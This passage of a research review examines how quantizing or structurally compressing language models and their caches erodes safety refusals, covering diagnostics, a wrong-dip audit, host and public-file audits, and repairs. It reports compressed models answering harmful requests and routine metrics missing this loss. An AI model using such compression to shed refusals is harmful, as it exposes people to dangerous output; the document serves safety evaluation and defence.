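If a shared scale reverses 30% of refusals and separate scales reverse 3%, PCR is 90%. In that case, refusals probably depend on narrow channels that the shared scale rounds too coarsely, as in the earlier derivation of channel ranges. Xu and colleagues call this "outlier-crushes-safety". A low PCR would mean that refusals depend on the wide channels themselves, so finer scales can't help ("outlier-as-safety"). In the third type, "multi-layer dilution", many layers each do some of the damage, so repairing one isn't enough.

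None of the 11 models is a clear example of the second type. The researchers set its upper limit at a PCR of 30%, but the models ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers still place Qwen2.5 7B, at 54.5%, in this group when they explain why rotation made it lose more refusals. Rotation mixes the channels together before rounding so that no channel is much wider than the rest. At 2 bits, it cut Gemma's lost refusals from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

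Zhang's constant could also explain Qwen's middling score. If a channel's values all lie between 100 and 101, a 4-bit grid centred on zero needs steps of about 14 to reach them, so they all round to the same number even if the channel has its own scale. Adding a zero-point shifts the grid to start at 100, and the steps shrink to 0.07. The layer scan used grids without a zero-point. If the PCR test did too, separate scales would have helped Qwen less than they could have. The constant would also explain why KIVI, an established method that gives each key channel its own scale and zero-point, reduced Qwen's losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%, a result that Xu and colleagues call anomalous.

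Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in a companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, that a model's type depends on how its developer carried out the later training, not on its architecture. The 11 models differ in both, so comparing them can't show which one determines the type, and a constant built into the key calculation looks more like a feature of the architecture.

### Repairing the cache

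The diagnostic leads to two main repairs. An operator can keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, or give each group of 64 channels its own scale. Xu and colleagues tried both on four models. The figures are percentages of AdvBench refusals lost.

| Model and precision | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Scale per 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
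| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |

This is the best evidence that the diagnosis is useful, because the wrong repair would have left Qwen or Gemma almost as badly damaged as before. The researchers then applied the procedure to OLMo 2 7B, which they hadn't used to develop it. Based on the result, they used finer scales, which reduced the losses on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58.0% to zero.

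Xu and colleagues report that their repairs recover up to 97% of lost refusals, but that figure comes from models such as Qwen and Gemma, where perplexity had already exploded. Recovery was lowest, at 52% and 59%, in Mistral 7B and Mixtral at 4 bits, the models whose losses an operator was most likely to overlook. A high PCR doesn't guarantee a large recovery. DeepSeek had a PCR of 87.5%, but KIVI recovered only 22.1% of its lost refusals at 2 bits.

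The repairs also use more memory than the paper states. Keeping 2 of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits enlarges a 4-bit cache by 21%, from 28 × 4 = 112 units to 26 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 136. The paper's figure of 7% is the share of layers kept at 16 bits, and each of those takes four times the space. For Phi-3.5-mini, the recommended repair keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3. This would make the cache about three times as large as a uniform 3-bit one, compared with the stated overhead of 47%. An operator might do better to store the whole cache at 8 bits, at which Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals.

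The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. Its description as a 20-prompt diagnostic applies only to the PCR step, since the layer scan needs at least 50 prompts. Even for PCR, 20 prompts produced no flips in Mixtral, Yi 34B or OLMo, so the researchers had to use more.

### Tests of serving software

Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache by rounding its numbers and immediately converting them back to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 7B with two 8-bit floating-point formats in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once. Both formats divide their bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a mantissa, which sets the precision. E4M3 has three mantissa bits, so the values it can represent between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart. E5M2 has only two, so its values in that range are 0.25 apart.

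With a 16-bit cache, Qwen refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. With 8-bit caches, it answered 7 of those 99 in the E4M3 format (7.1%, 95% CI 3.5% to 13.9%) and 30 in E5M2 (30.3%, 95% CI 22.1% to 40.0%). Simulated 8-bit rounding had reversed only 0.2% of refusals, so the number of bits alone poorly predicts how many refusals will be reversed.

In the abstract of a conference version, Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a "production default" and E5M2 the standard format, but the vLLM documentation does not support this. According to AWS, which maintains a version of vLLM for its own chips, the cache uses the model's own precision unless the operator changes the setting, and the plain "fp8" option selects E4M3. *A Dive into LLM Quantization* also lists E4M3 as the 8-bit format for running models and E5M2 as the format for training them. The 7.1% loss is therefore closer to what an operator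 would see after turning on 8-bit storage, though it comes from a model family whose keys are unusually hard to round.

Newer models may be less affected. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested E4M3 on four models with 27 to 70 billion weights, leaving every scale at 1.0, as vLLM does when the operator skips calibration. Scores on reasoning tests fell by at most 2 points, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B kept 94% to 98% of their performance on long-text tests. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, Qwen3 14B with an 8-bit cache chose a different token about 40% of the time, even without random sampling. Some of that may be drift, since two replies that differ at one word often continue differently.

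Kübler and colleagues also found a fault that no simulation of rounding would have revealed. On one generation of Nvidia chips, the program added up long series of 8-bit products too imprecisely. When a model had to find one fact in a text of 128,000 tokens, accuracy dropped from 91% to 13%. A correction brought it back to 89%. Xu and colleagues had found that longer texts didn't consistently increase the loss of refusals, but they only tested texts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

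These accuracy tests covered retrieval, mathematics, science and programming. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, which examines caches stored in fewer bits, uses the same five benchmarks. None of them contains harmful requests, so they don't measure whether a model still refuses such requests.

Other routine measurements can also miss a loss of refusals. Xu and colleagues tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. With a 3-bit cache, the main model stopped refusing altogether. It still accepted 43.4% of the drafted tokens, compared with 38.8% with a 16-bit cache, and ran at almost the same speed. An operator monitoring only acceptance rate and speed would have had no reason to intervene.

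### Faulty public files

People who run models themselves usually download a file that someone else has quantized. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 such files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them (2.3%) solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision files of the same models worked. All seven were small models (at most 4 billion weights) quantized to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight, and they made up 15% of the files in that group.

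These files produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. One wrote a fluent introduction and the first lines of a function but left out the function itself. Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so they were not corrupted. The library had used a form of rounding without sample text. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, adding sample text raised the score at three precisions from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks. Measuring perplexity would have exposed all five files, since it was at least 27 times the original model's.

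Patodiya tested only programming, so the study can't show whether any of the files had lost refusals. It does show that a public file may receive little checking. The library pages gave no sign that anyone had tested the files, and in October 2026, two months after the first test, the library still offered the five faulty ones unchanged.

One of the seven is also relevant to Kadadekar's list of hidden dangers. The list includes Llama 3.2 1B in the 3-bit format Q3_K_S because its refusals fell while its quality score rose slightly. The Ollama library's file for the same model and format solved 6 of the 164 programming tasks. If the two files were alike, the compressed model was badly damaged in general, and the quality score was too crude to show the damage.

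### Differences between hosts

Customers who pay a host to run an open-weight model often know little about the precision at which it runs. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compares hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing providers. Its main case is GLM 5.2, which the developer, Z.AI, released at 8 bits and two other hosts offered at 4. Each host received 30 difficult mathematics problems three times. Z.AI's service was correct on 88 of its 90 attempts, and the 4-bit services were correct on 82 and 85.

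A difference that small could be chance. Stronger evidence comes from a statistical test that compares many sampled replies from two services and estimates whether the same model could have produced both sets. It distinguished each 4-bit service from the developer's. An earlier use of the test, in 2024, found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from the weights that Meta had released. Neither result proves that lower precision was the cause, because hosts also use different software and settings. OpenRouter's "FP4" label doesn't specify the rounding method or whether the host has also compressed the cache.

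Some hosts disclose more. VIDRAFT's model page for *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* states that both the weights and the cache use 8 bits and describes the model as "unmodified in behaviour". Only a comparison of the model's replies with the original model's could support that description. To cover safety, the comparison would have to include requests that the original refuses.

The comparison of hosts measured cost and success at mathematics, not refusals, but it mentions the nearest thing to an observed incident in a live service. An operator called Umans offered GLM 5.2 at 4 bits for four days, then withdrew it because users reported that the model's reasoning broke down. Xu and colleagues' vLLM result comes from a laboratory test of software that live services use. Neither they nor the audits of hosts and public files document a live service answering harmful requests because someone had compressed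 the model or its cache. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since these audits didn't look for one and a customer who gets a harmful answer has no 16-bit reply to compare it with.

### Models shipped at their trained precision

Developers can avoid one source of error by training a model at the same precision in which they release it. OpenAI did this for most of the weights in gpt-oss, and Moonshot AI did it for Kimi K2 Thinking and the later Kimi K3. The model-hosting company Together AI reports that DeepSeek-V4 was also trained with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

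The comparison of hosts gives some evidence that this helps. It included DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained for 4 bits. The statistical test couldn't distinguish two 4-bit services from DeepSeek's own, and their replies differed in length by at most 3.5%. Umans drew the same lesson from its trial and now serves models only at the precision of their final training. But the comparison had only one model of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of training from other differences between GLM and DeepSeek.

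Even when the weights ship at their trained precision, the operator chooses the precision of the cache. Kübler and colleagues recommend an 8-bit cache in the layers of gpt-oss-20b that attend to the whole text. They measured the speedup on that model but tested accuracy on four others. An operator who follows their advice runs gpt-oss in a configuration that OpenAI's refusal tests may not have covered.

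## An internal audit that predicts which answers fail

The tests described so far detect lost refusals only after someone has compressed the model. Deng's audit examines the model before compression to find answers that are likely to fail afterwards. It assumes that some answers are correct only because the last layers override a wrong answer favoured by the middle layers. If compression damages the last layers, the model gives the wrong answer.

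### Measuring the wrong-dip

Deng's main test set has 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in one polarity operator, a word such as "not" that reverses the right answer. Each pair has two single-token candidate answers, one correct for each context.

A model normally scores tokens only after its last layer, so the audit needs a way to see which answer each earlier layer favours. It uses the logit lens, which takes the activations h_ℓ at layer ℓ and multiplies them by W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to score tokens at the end:

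logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ.

A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability. If answer a is right in context c₁ and answer b is right in context c₂, the audit computes the margin between the answers in each context and subtracts one margin from the other:

m_ℓ(c) = logit_ℓ(a) − logit_ℓ(b)

D_ℓ = m_ℓ(c₁) − m_ℓ(c₂).

The subtraction cancels any general preference for one of the two words. When D_ℓ is negative, a model that stopped at layer ℓ would get at least one of the answers wrong, because getting both right requires a positive first margin and a negative second one. The wrong-dip is the size of the largest swing against the final answer between 25% and 90% of the model's depth.

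The figures in this example are invented. In the first context a shop is open, and in the second it is not open. The question is whether Ana can buy bread there now. The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

| Depth | Margin, "open" | Margin, "not open" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
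| 100% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

Both final answers are correct, but at 60% of depth the model leans towards "yes" in both contexts, and more strongly when the shop is closed. The wrong-dip is therefore 0.8. Another pair could reach the same final difference of 4.0 without falling below zero, and a test of outputs couldn't distinguish the two pairs. Deng predicts that the first pair is more likely to fail when compression damages the late layers.

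### Checking the dip by transplanting activations

The logit lens alone is weak evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, notes that the lens assumes middle layers store information in the format the output layer expects, and that it shows correlation, not causation. The margin may also compare two words that the model is very unlikely to produce. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the probability of the answer was close to chance in early layers and often rose sharply only near the end.

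Deng therefore repeated the measurement with a method based on *Patchscopes* (2024). The method copies a token's activations at one layer into a separate run of the model on different text, and the remaining layers finish that run. If activations from a middle layer push the second run towards the wrong answer, they contain a preference for that answer that the model's later layers can use. Deng applied this check to 17 models from three families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

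The lens and the transplants can give very different results. On one set of test items, the lens gave a dip of 0.716 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.487 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The transplants gave 0.049 and 0.129, reversing the order. Deng warns that the lens can overstate a family's dip thirty-fold, and says that comparisons between families must use the transplants. But the audit that Deng recommends to engineers takes only one pass through the model per item, so it must use the lens. This audit may still rank the answers within one model, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

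The transplants are also limited because, as *Patchscopes* explains, moving the activations cuts them off from the original text. In the original run, later layers can still use the word "not", but after a transplant they can't. A transplant can therefore produce the wrong answer even when the information needed for the right one was available elsewhere in the same layer. It shows only what the activations at one position contain, which is less than the whole model has computed by that layer.

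### Differences between model families

Deng used the transplants to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning increased the average wrong-dip by 0.182 in Qwen2.5 32B but reduced it by 0.028 in Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B fell between the two families. Within Qwen2.5, the two smallest models hardly changed, and the increase appeared in models with 3 billion weights or more.

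The increase in the larger Qwen models is up to 9.7 standard errors, well beyond what chance would explain. The decrease in Llama is 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference this large in about one comparison in fifty, and Deng made several comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that Llama's tuning didn't increase the dip, rather than that it reduced it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* gives some independent support for the effect of size. It found that the further training that produced DeepSeek's R1 models made a 32-billion-weight model settle on its answers in later layers, but had much less effect on a 7-billion-weight model.

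Deng attributes the differences to the developers' training recipes. The comparison within each family partly supports this, since the base and tuned versions share an architecture. But the tuning includes general instruction training as well as any refusal training, so an increase in the dip can't be attributed specifically to safety training.

The dip also depends on the task. Deng built another 200 pairs to test role binding, or keeping track of who did what to whom, such as whether Ana paid Ben or Ben paid Ana. The average dip was 0.16 on negation and 0.47 on role binding in Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.05 and 0.29 in Llama 3 8B. A model with a small dip on negation may have a large one on another task, so testing negation alone isn't enough to clear a model.

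### Failures after structural compression

Deng then damaged the models and recorded which correct answers became wrong. High-dip items were 3 to 7 times as likely to fail as low-dip items when Deng applied low-rank compression to the late layers. Deng reports similar results for removing layers and pruning channels.

The ratio doesn't measure how many answers failed. In one comparison of Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3 8B, at least 94% of answers survived late low-rank compression, which leaves at most 17 failures among 278 items. If 16 failed, 14 of them in the half with the larger dips and 2 in the other half, the ratio would be 7, but 125 of the 139 high-dip answers would still have survived. The audit would help auditors decide which answers to test first, but most of its warnings would be false alarms.

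Deng also tested the proposed cause more directly by weakening the late layers of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. On role binding, 29.3% of high-dip answers flipped, compared with 3.4% of low-dip answers. Some difference was likely because a dip is by definition an error that later layers correct, but the size of the difference suggests that high-dip answers do rely on those layers.

Harder items provide further support. In a set of 256 items of varying complexity, late low-rank compression flipped 62% of Llama 3 8B's answers about one relationship and 90% of those about two. If Deng scored each answer separately, random guessing would have flipped about half, so at 90% the compressed model must have been choosing the wrong answer consistently, as a wrong preference in the middle layers would make it do. But the dip didn't rise steadily with complexity. Deng also discarded the fourth level,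 which was meant to be the hardest, after seeing the results, because its items repeated the relationship close to the question, which made them easier.

Results were mixed for compression of the middle layers, which did more damage than compression of the late layers. On 240 items, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B was right 96.7% of the time before compression. Low-rank compression of the late layers to rank 64 reduced this to 93.8%, a net loss of 7 answers. Compressing the middle layers to the same rank reduced it to 69.6%, a loss of 65. Someone compressing a whole model would damage both regions, and the dip is a less reliable guide to failures caused by compressing the middle layers, which are more numerous.

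An auditor who compares two models by their dips can also misjudge which is more fragile. When Deng trained the same Qwen model further on correct answers alone, its dip as measured by transplants rose from 0.230 to 0.378. But its accuracy also rose, from 93.8% to 99.9% after late compression and from 69.6% to 87.2% after middle-layer compression. The extra training probably widened the final margins enough to outweigh the larger dip.

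### Quantization failures and the final margin

The dip didn't predict which answers would fail after quantization. The margin between the two answers at the intact model's last layer predicted these failures better. Deng therefore recommends the dip for auditing structural compression and the last-layer margin for auditing quantization.

The evidence for this division comes from few failures. With a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, rounding to 4 bits changed 1 to 4 answers out of about 270. At 3 bits, 87% to 89% of answers survived. Deng reports correlations with failure of −0.30 to −0.35 for the margin and 0.06 to 0.12 for the dip. If these are rank correlations, they can't come from the 4-bit test, because with only 4 failures even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.21. If they come from the 3-bit test, a failed answer had the smaller margin in roughly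 76% to 82% of comparisons with a surviving one, and the larger dip in 55% to 61%.

A coarser 3-bit test, with one scale per channel, is less informative because about half of the answers survived it, which is close to what guessing between two options would give. When a model is nearly guessing, no measurement of the original model can predict much. Deng also couldn't get AWQ or GPTQ to run, so the study doesn't cover them.

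Other studies support using the margin to predict which choices quantization will change. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two models that fill in many tokens of a text at once, with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. When the researchers compared a token choice that flipped with one that didn't, the flipped choice had the smaller original margin 98.7% of the time in one model and 93.9% in the other. About half of the choices with the smallest margins flipped.

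A tester without access to the margins can only estimate them from how often a model errs, which is less accurate. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* reports how often two versions of Google's Gemma 4 called software tools that weren't available to them. Before quantization, the rates were almost the same, at 19.5% and 19.3% of calls. After quantization to 4 bits, they were 38.3% and 23.1%.

Deng describes the contrast between the two kinds of compression as a double dissociation. That would require the dip to predict structural failures better than the margin does and quantization failures worse, but Deng doesn't report how well the margin predicts structural failures. *Sirius-Tiamat* suggests that it might predict them well. The model in that study has 421 million weights and chooses between listed options. When the researchers removed its top eight layers, a flipped decision had a smaller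 original margin than an unflipped one in 91% of comparisons. The figure was lower when they removed only parts of layers, at 78% for a tenth of the units in the feed-forward blocks and 72% for a quarter of the attention heads. This was a small model of a different type, so Deng's models may behave differently.

One of Deng's results suggests that the dip contains information that the final margin lacks. Quantization mostly didn't flip high-dip answers, though it should have flipped them too if they were just the answers with narrow final margins. Comparing high-dip and low-dip answers with equal final margins would show how much the dip adds.

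The two kinds of compression may also differ less than the contrast implies. Almeida Felicio measured how many token choices flipped for a given overall change in a model's probabilities, across nine ways of compressing or disturbing the model. Only layer removal differed reliably from the rest, and it flipped just 5.5% fewer tokens than expected. But the study counted flips, so it doesn't directly test Deng's claim about which answers flip.

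### From one-word choices to written answers

Choosing between two given words is much easier than writing an answer. Deng moved closer to ordinary use by testing short stories that posed the same kinds of problem, though they still ended in a controlled choice between answers. High-dip items were again significantly more likely to fail under structural damage.

Whether the dip predicts failures in free writing is unresolved. Low-rank compression of the late layers at rank 512, the mildest setting, cut the judge's score for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to 0.04. Llama 3 8B declined more gradually, to 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 as compression increased. Because even the mildest setting broke Qwen, Deng couldn't create a partly damaged version to check whether high-dip answers failed first. Deng concludes that free writing has a separate weakness that the dip doesn't detect: a compressed model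 may favour the right answer internally but be unable to express it.

In the one-word tests, by contrast, the base version of the same Qwen model kept 93.8% accuracy on two-way choices after late compression to rank 64, which discards far more than rank 512 does. If Deng compressed the same matrices in both tests, a model that passed the one-word test could have been almost useless for writing. An engineer would notice such a failure, and the free-writing test showed no milder damage in Qwen that might go unnoticed.

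### Replications and related findings

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the wrong-dip. The paper has a single author, and most of its results come from a single random seed. Deng used three seeds only for the main training experiment on the 7-billion-weight model. Measuring the dip in a finished model should involve little randomness, so the narrow choice of test items may weaken that measurement more than the single seed does. Repeating the work should be fairly easy, because Deng has promised to release the code and says the core results need only one GPU with 24 GB of memory.

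The closest independent study of negation, *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It gave six models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …" and compared the logits of a right and a wrong ending. The right ending had the higher logit only 45% to 58% of the time. The middle layers processed the negation correctly, but attention in later layers promoted the wrong ending. Largely disabling late attention raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These are the best results over all possible starting layers, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

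Both findings can be true because they concern different answers. Deng studied items that the models nearly always got right, where late layers could rescue an answer but had little chance to spoil one. Many of Zhou and colleagues' items ended in a wrong answer, where the reverse applies. Late layers may therefore help on some questions and do harm on others, so damage to them could correct some answers and break others. An audit that counts only rescued answers would miss the ones that damage corrects.

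The reverse pattern also varies between models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens to study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In Gemma 2 2B, the signal separating sycophantic from correct replies was strongest 73% of the way through the layers and then weakened, as if late layers were overriding a correct answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal rose until the last layer. This agrees with Deng that a result about late layers in one model family can't be assumed to hold in another.

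Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, provides the best independent support for late correction, in one of the models that Deng used. Rana asked Qwen2.5 7B questions such as the capital of France and told it not to use the obvious word. When the model avoided the word, the word's probability rose to a peak around layer 25 of 28 and then fell. Replacing the activations in layers 20 to 27 with those from a run without the instruction raised the probability by up to 38 percentage points, while doing the same in early layers had no effect. The correction therefore took place in the late layers. But the peak came at about 90% of depth, at the edge of the range that Deng searches, and the word's probability was almost zero up to layer 21. Rana's late reversal may be a different process from the middle-layer dip.

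### From wrong answers to lost refusals

Deng's claim that the audit identifies models with fragile safety behaviour goes beyond the experiments. Most items test negation and role binding, and only a subset is relevant to safety. Deng didn't send the models any harmful requests or count any refusals. A model that overlooks a "not" could misapply a safety rule, but refusing to help with a crime is a different task from working out whether a shop is open.

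There is some evidence that refusals also depend on late computation. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. An operator can save computing time by running fewer passes, or loops. With two loops instead of four, one model with 1.4 billion weights kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. The researchers first excluded garbled replies, so broken text doesn't explain the rise.

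A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop as after all four. The information needed to identify harm was therefore present early, but the model needed the missing loops to turn it into a refusal. The researchers also made a measurement similar to a wrong-dip for refusals. At each depth, they compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a sentence that refuses, and the results agreed with their tests of generated text.

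However, these models are unusual because their developers design them to run at different depths. When Azizi and colleagues cut an ordinary model, Qwen3 1.7B, to half its layers, it broke down generally, with no selective loss of safety. It solved under 1% of the mathematics problems, and nearly all its replies to both harmful and harmless requests were labelled refusals.

*SafeDepth* (2026), which examines models that skip some layers to save time, found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing. In one example, a classifier reading layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, but skipping layer 21 led the model to write a fake news report. In total, 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to a harmful answer even though the activations at layer 20 indicated danger. In models that process images and text, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that suppressing refusal-related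 activations had the greatest effect in late layers.

In these cases the middle layers contain the right information about the request, and later layers must act on it. In a wrong-dip, the middle layers favour the wrong answer. A model could recognise harm early and still lean towards complying until late in the computation. This would appear as a dip if the audit compared a refusing word with a complying one, but Deng didn't make that comparison, so this is still a guess.

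Other evidence points to the middle layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted how many refusals this restored. In every search over blocks of four layers, copying the feed-forward weights of layers 8 to 11, about 25% to 43% of the way through the model, restored the most refusals. Copying all the weights of the last five layers restored 7 of 30 refusals on one test in the first pair of models, and none in the second.

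The study is small, with 30 prompts per test and two pairs of models. Zong and colleagues looked for weights that were enough to produce refusals, so late layers could still be necessary for refusals even if safety training changed those layers little. But if compression removes refusals mainly by damaging these middle layers, the damage is in layers where Deng's predictions were mixed.

A direct test would measure the margin between a refusing and a complying first token at every layer of an intact model, for a few hundred harmful requests, and then check whether compression first removes the refusals with the largest dips in that margin. Dhoka and colleagues have already done part of this work by removing layers from four small models and counting refusals before and after, using automatic labels that matched a person's on 92% of 240 replies. Measuring the dip in the original models on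 the same prompts would show whether it predicts which refusals are lost, and whether it does so better than the margin at the final layer.

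## Tests of methods that preserve or restore safety

Researchers have proposed ways to protect a model's safety behaviour before, during and after compression. Several reduce harmful answers, some sharply, but few of the tests checked whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests. Some of the methods also use much of the memory that compression was meant to save.

### Training against the wrong-dip

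If high-dip answers fail because they depend on late correction, training a model to favour the right answer earlier should help them survive compression. Deng tested this on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, using LoRA, a cheap form of training that adds small matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. Some copies trained only on correct answers. Others trained on the same data with an extra penalty:

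loss = answer loss + λ · penalty.

The penalty applies when layers between 30% and 85% of the model's depth favour the wrong answer, and it grows the more strongly they favour it. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. Deng trained three copies of each kind from different random seeds and tested them on 240 questions with new verbs, facts and sentence patterns. The table gives average accuracy.

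| Compression | No extra training | Correct answers only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 4-bit rounding | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 3-bit rounding | 46.3% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Low-rank, late layers | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Low-rank, middle layers | 69.6% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement under middle-layer compression came from ordinary training, which added 17.6 percentage points. The penalty added another 7.1, or about 17 answers out of 240. Its net gains for the three seeds were 30, 11 and 10 answers. The first two gains were individually statistically significant, and the third was just short of significance (p = 0.064). It is therefore fairly certain that the penalty helps, but the estimated size of its effect depends heavily on the first seed.

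The penalty gave no clear gain under quantization, but these tests could hardly have shown one, because both kinds of trained copy scored perfectly at 4 bits and every copy scored close to chance at 3 bits. The dip predicts failures best under late-layer compression, but that test also left almost no room for improvement.

In a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, each training run took about 30 seconds. Training on correct answers alone raised perplexity on general text by about 19%, compared with about 4% when the penalty was added. The training happens before compression, so it doesn't reduce the memory saved.

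Deng also suggests watching the dip during training, because accuracy reaches its maximum early and then can't be used to tell a robust model from a fragile one. Across five ways of training the smaller model, the final dips were 0.66, 0.56, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, and accuracy after middle-layer compression was 88.7%, 85.0%, 90.0%, 97.5% and 97.5%. The dip is a rough guide to robustness, since the model with the largest dip did better than the one with the next largest, although Deng calls the relationship monotonic. In one comparison at 7 billion weights, training only the last quarter of the layers preserved more accuracy than the penalty did (96.3% against 92.5%).

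These results don't show that the penalty protects refusals, because the models had no safety training to lose and the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. To protect refusals, a developer would probably have to penalise middle layers that favour complying with a harmful request, then count refusals after compression to check whether this worked.

### Safety training with disturbed weights

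Liu and colleagues used a method that did target refusals. They gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short stage of zeroth-order optimization. This technique estimates how to improve the weights by disturbing them and measuring the result, without calculating the gradient directly. If θ stands for the weights, v for a random disturbance, β for its size and f for the safety loss, the estimate is

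g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β.

If the loss is 0.50 after adding the disturbance to the weights and 0.40 after subtracting it, the training step moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss across nearby weight values. Quantization also moves weights a short distance, so the quantized model should be safer too.

The researchers applied these steps to the layers where noise or rounding harmed safety most. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after quantization, measured with three methods of labelling replies.

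| Precision and labelling method | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, HarmBench classifier | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights, Llama Guard 3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 4-bit weights, refusal phrases | 22.8 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| W4A4, HarmBench classifier | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| W4A4, Llama Guard 3 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| W4A4, refusal phrases | 41.3 | 31.7 | 27.3 |

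Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. The zeroth-order steps added little when only the weights were rounded, and helped more when the activations were rounded too. Judging from the percentages, each test used about 300 requests, so one percentage point is about three requests. As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the zeroth-order steps with ten more steps of ordinary training. The zeroth-order version gave fewer harmful answers on average, so its benefit didn't come only from longer training.

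The evidence for targeting particular layers is mixed. When the steps were applied to the whole model, the 4-bit copy answered 6.7%, 5.7% and 8.3% of requests by the three measures, better than the targeted version on all of them. Under W4A4, the whole-model version did worse than the targeted one on all three, at 14.0%, 19.7% and 33.3%.

The extra stage took 152 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary training, and used about a third as much GPU memory. Both stages slightly reduced the model's general ability. The 4-bit copy's average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 65.3% to 62.7% after safety training, and to 62.2% after the zeroth-order steps. Liu and colleagues didn't test the model on harmless requests, so it may simply have become more reluctant to answer requests of any kind.

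### Contrastive alignment quantization

A developer can also change what the quantization method minimises. Some methods rescale and rotate a layer's weights before rounding, and apply the opposite change to its inputs. The two changes cancel out at full precision, but they alter the rounding errors. Wee and colleagues choose these changes with a loss that compares the quantized model with two others, the aligned model and its pre-trained version:

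L = L_pull − α · L_push.

Both terms use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. L_pull measures the quantized model's distance from the aligned model, over the aligned model's 500 most likely next tokens. L_push measures its distance from the pre-trained model, over the 500 tokens on which the pre-trained and aligned models differ most. A low L means the quantized model is close to the aligned model and far from the pre-trained one. The researchers set α, the weight on L_push, to 0.75.

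For example, suppose a reply can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, and the pre-trained model gives it 20%. The loss for three possible quantized models would be:

| Quantized model's probability of "Sorry" | L_pull | L_push | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

Overshooting the aligned model gives a lower loss than matching it, and matching it gives a lower loss than drifting back towards the pre-trained one. Wee and colleagues argue in an appendix that an exact match is optimal when α = 1 and all tokens are included. The example contradicts this, since the 99% model also has the lower loss at α = 1. In practice the method can alter only rounding errors, which limits how far the model can overshoot. The risk is still a good reason to check whether the model refuses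 more harmless requests, which the researchers didn't do.

The loss can also be unstable. At α = 1, perplexity rose above 69,000 in two variants that chose the tokens differently, but stayed at 8.43 with the researchers' choice of tokens.

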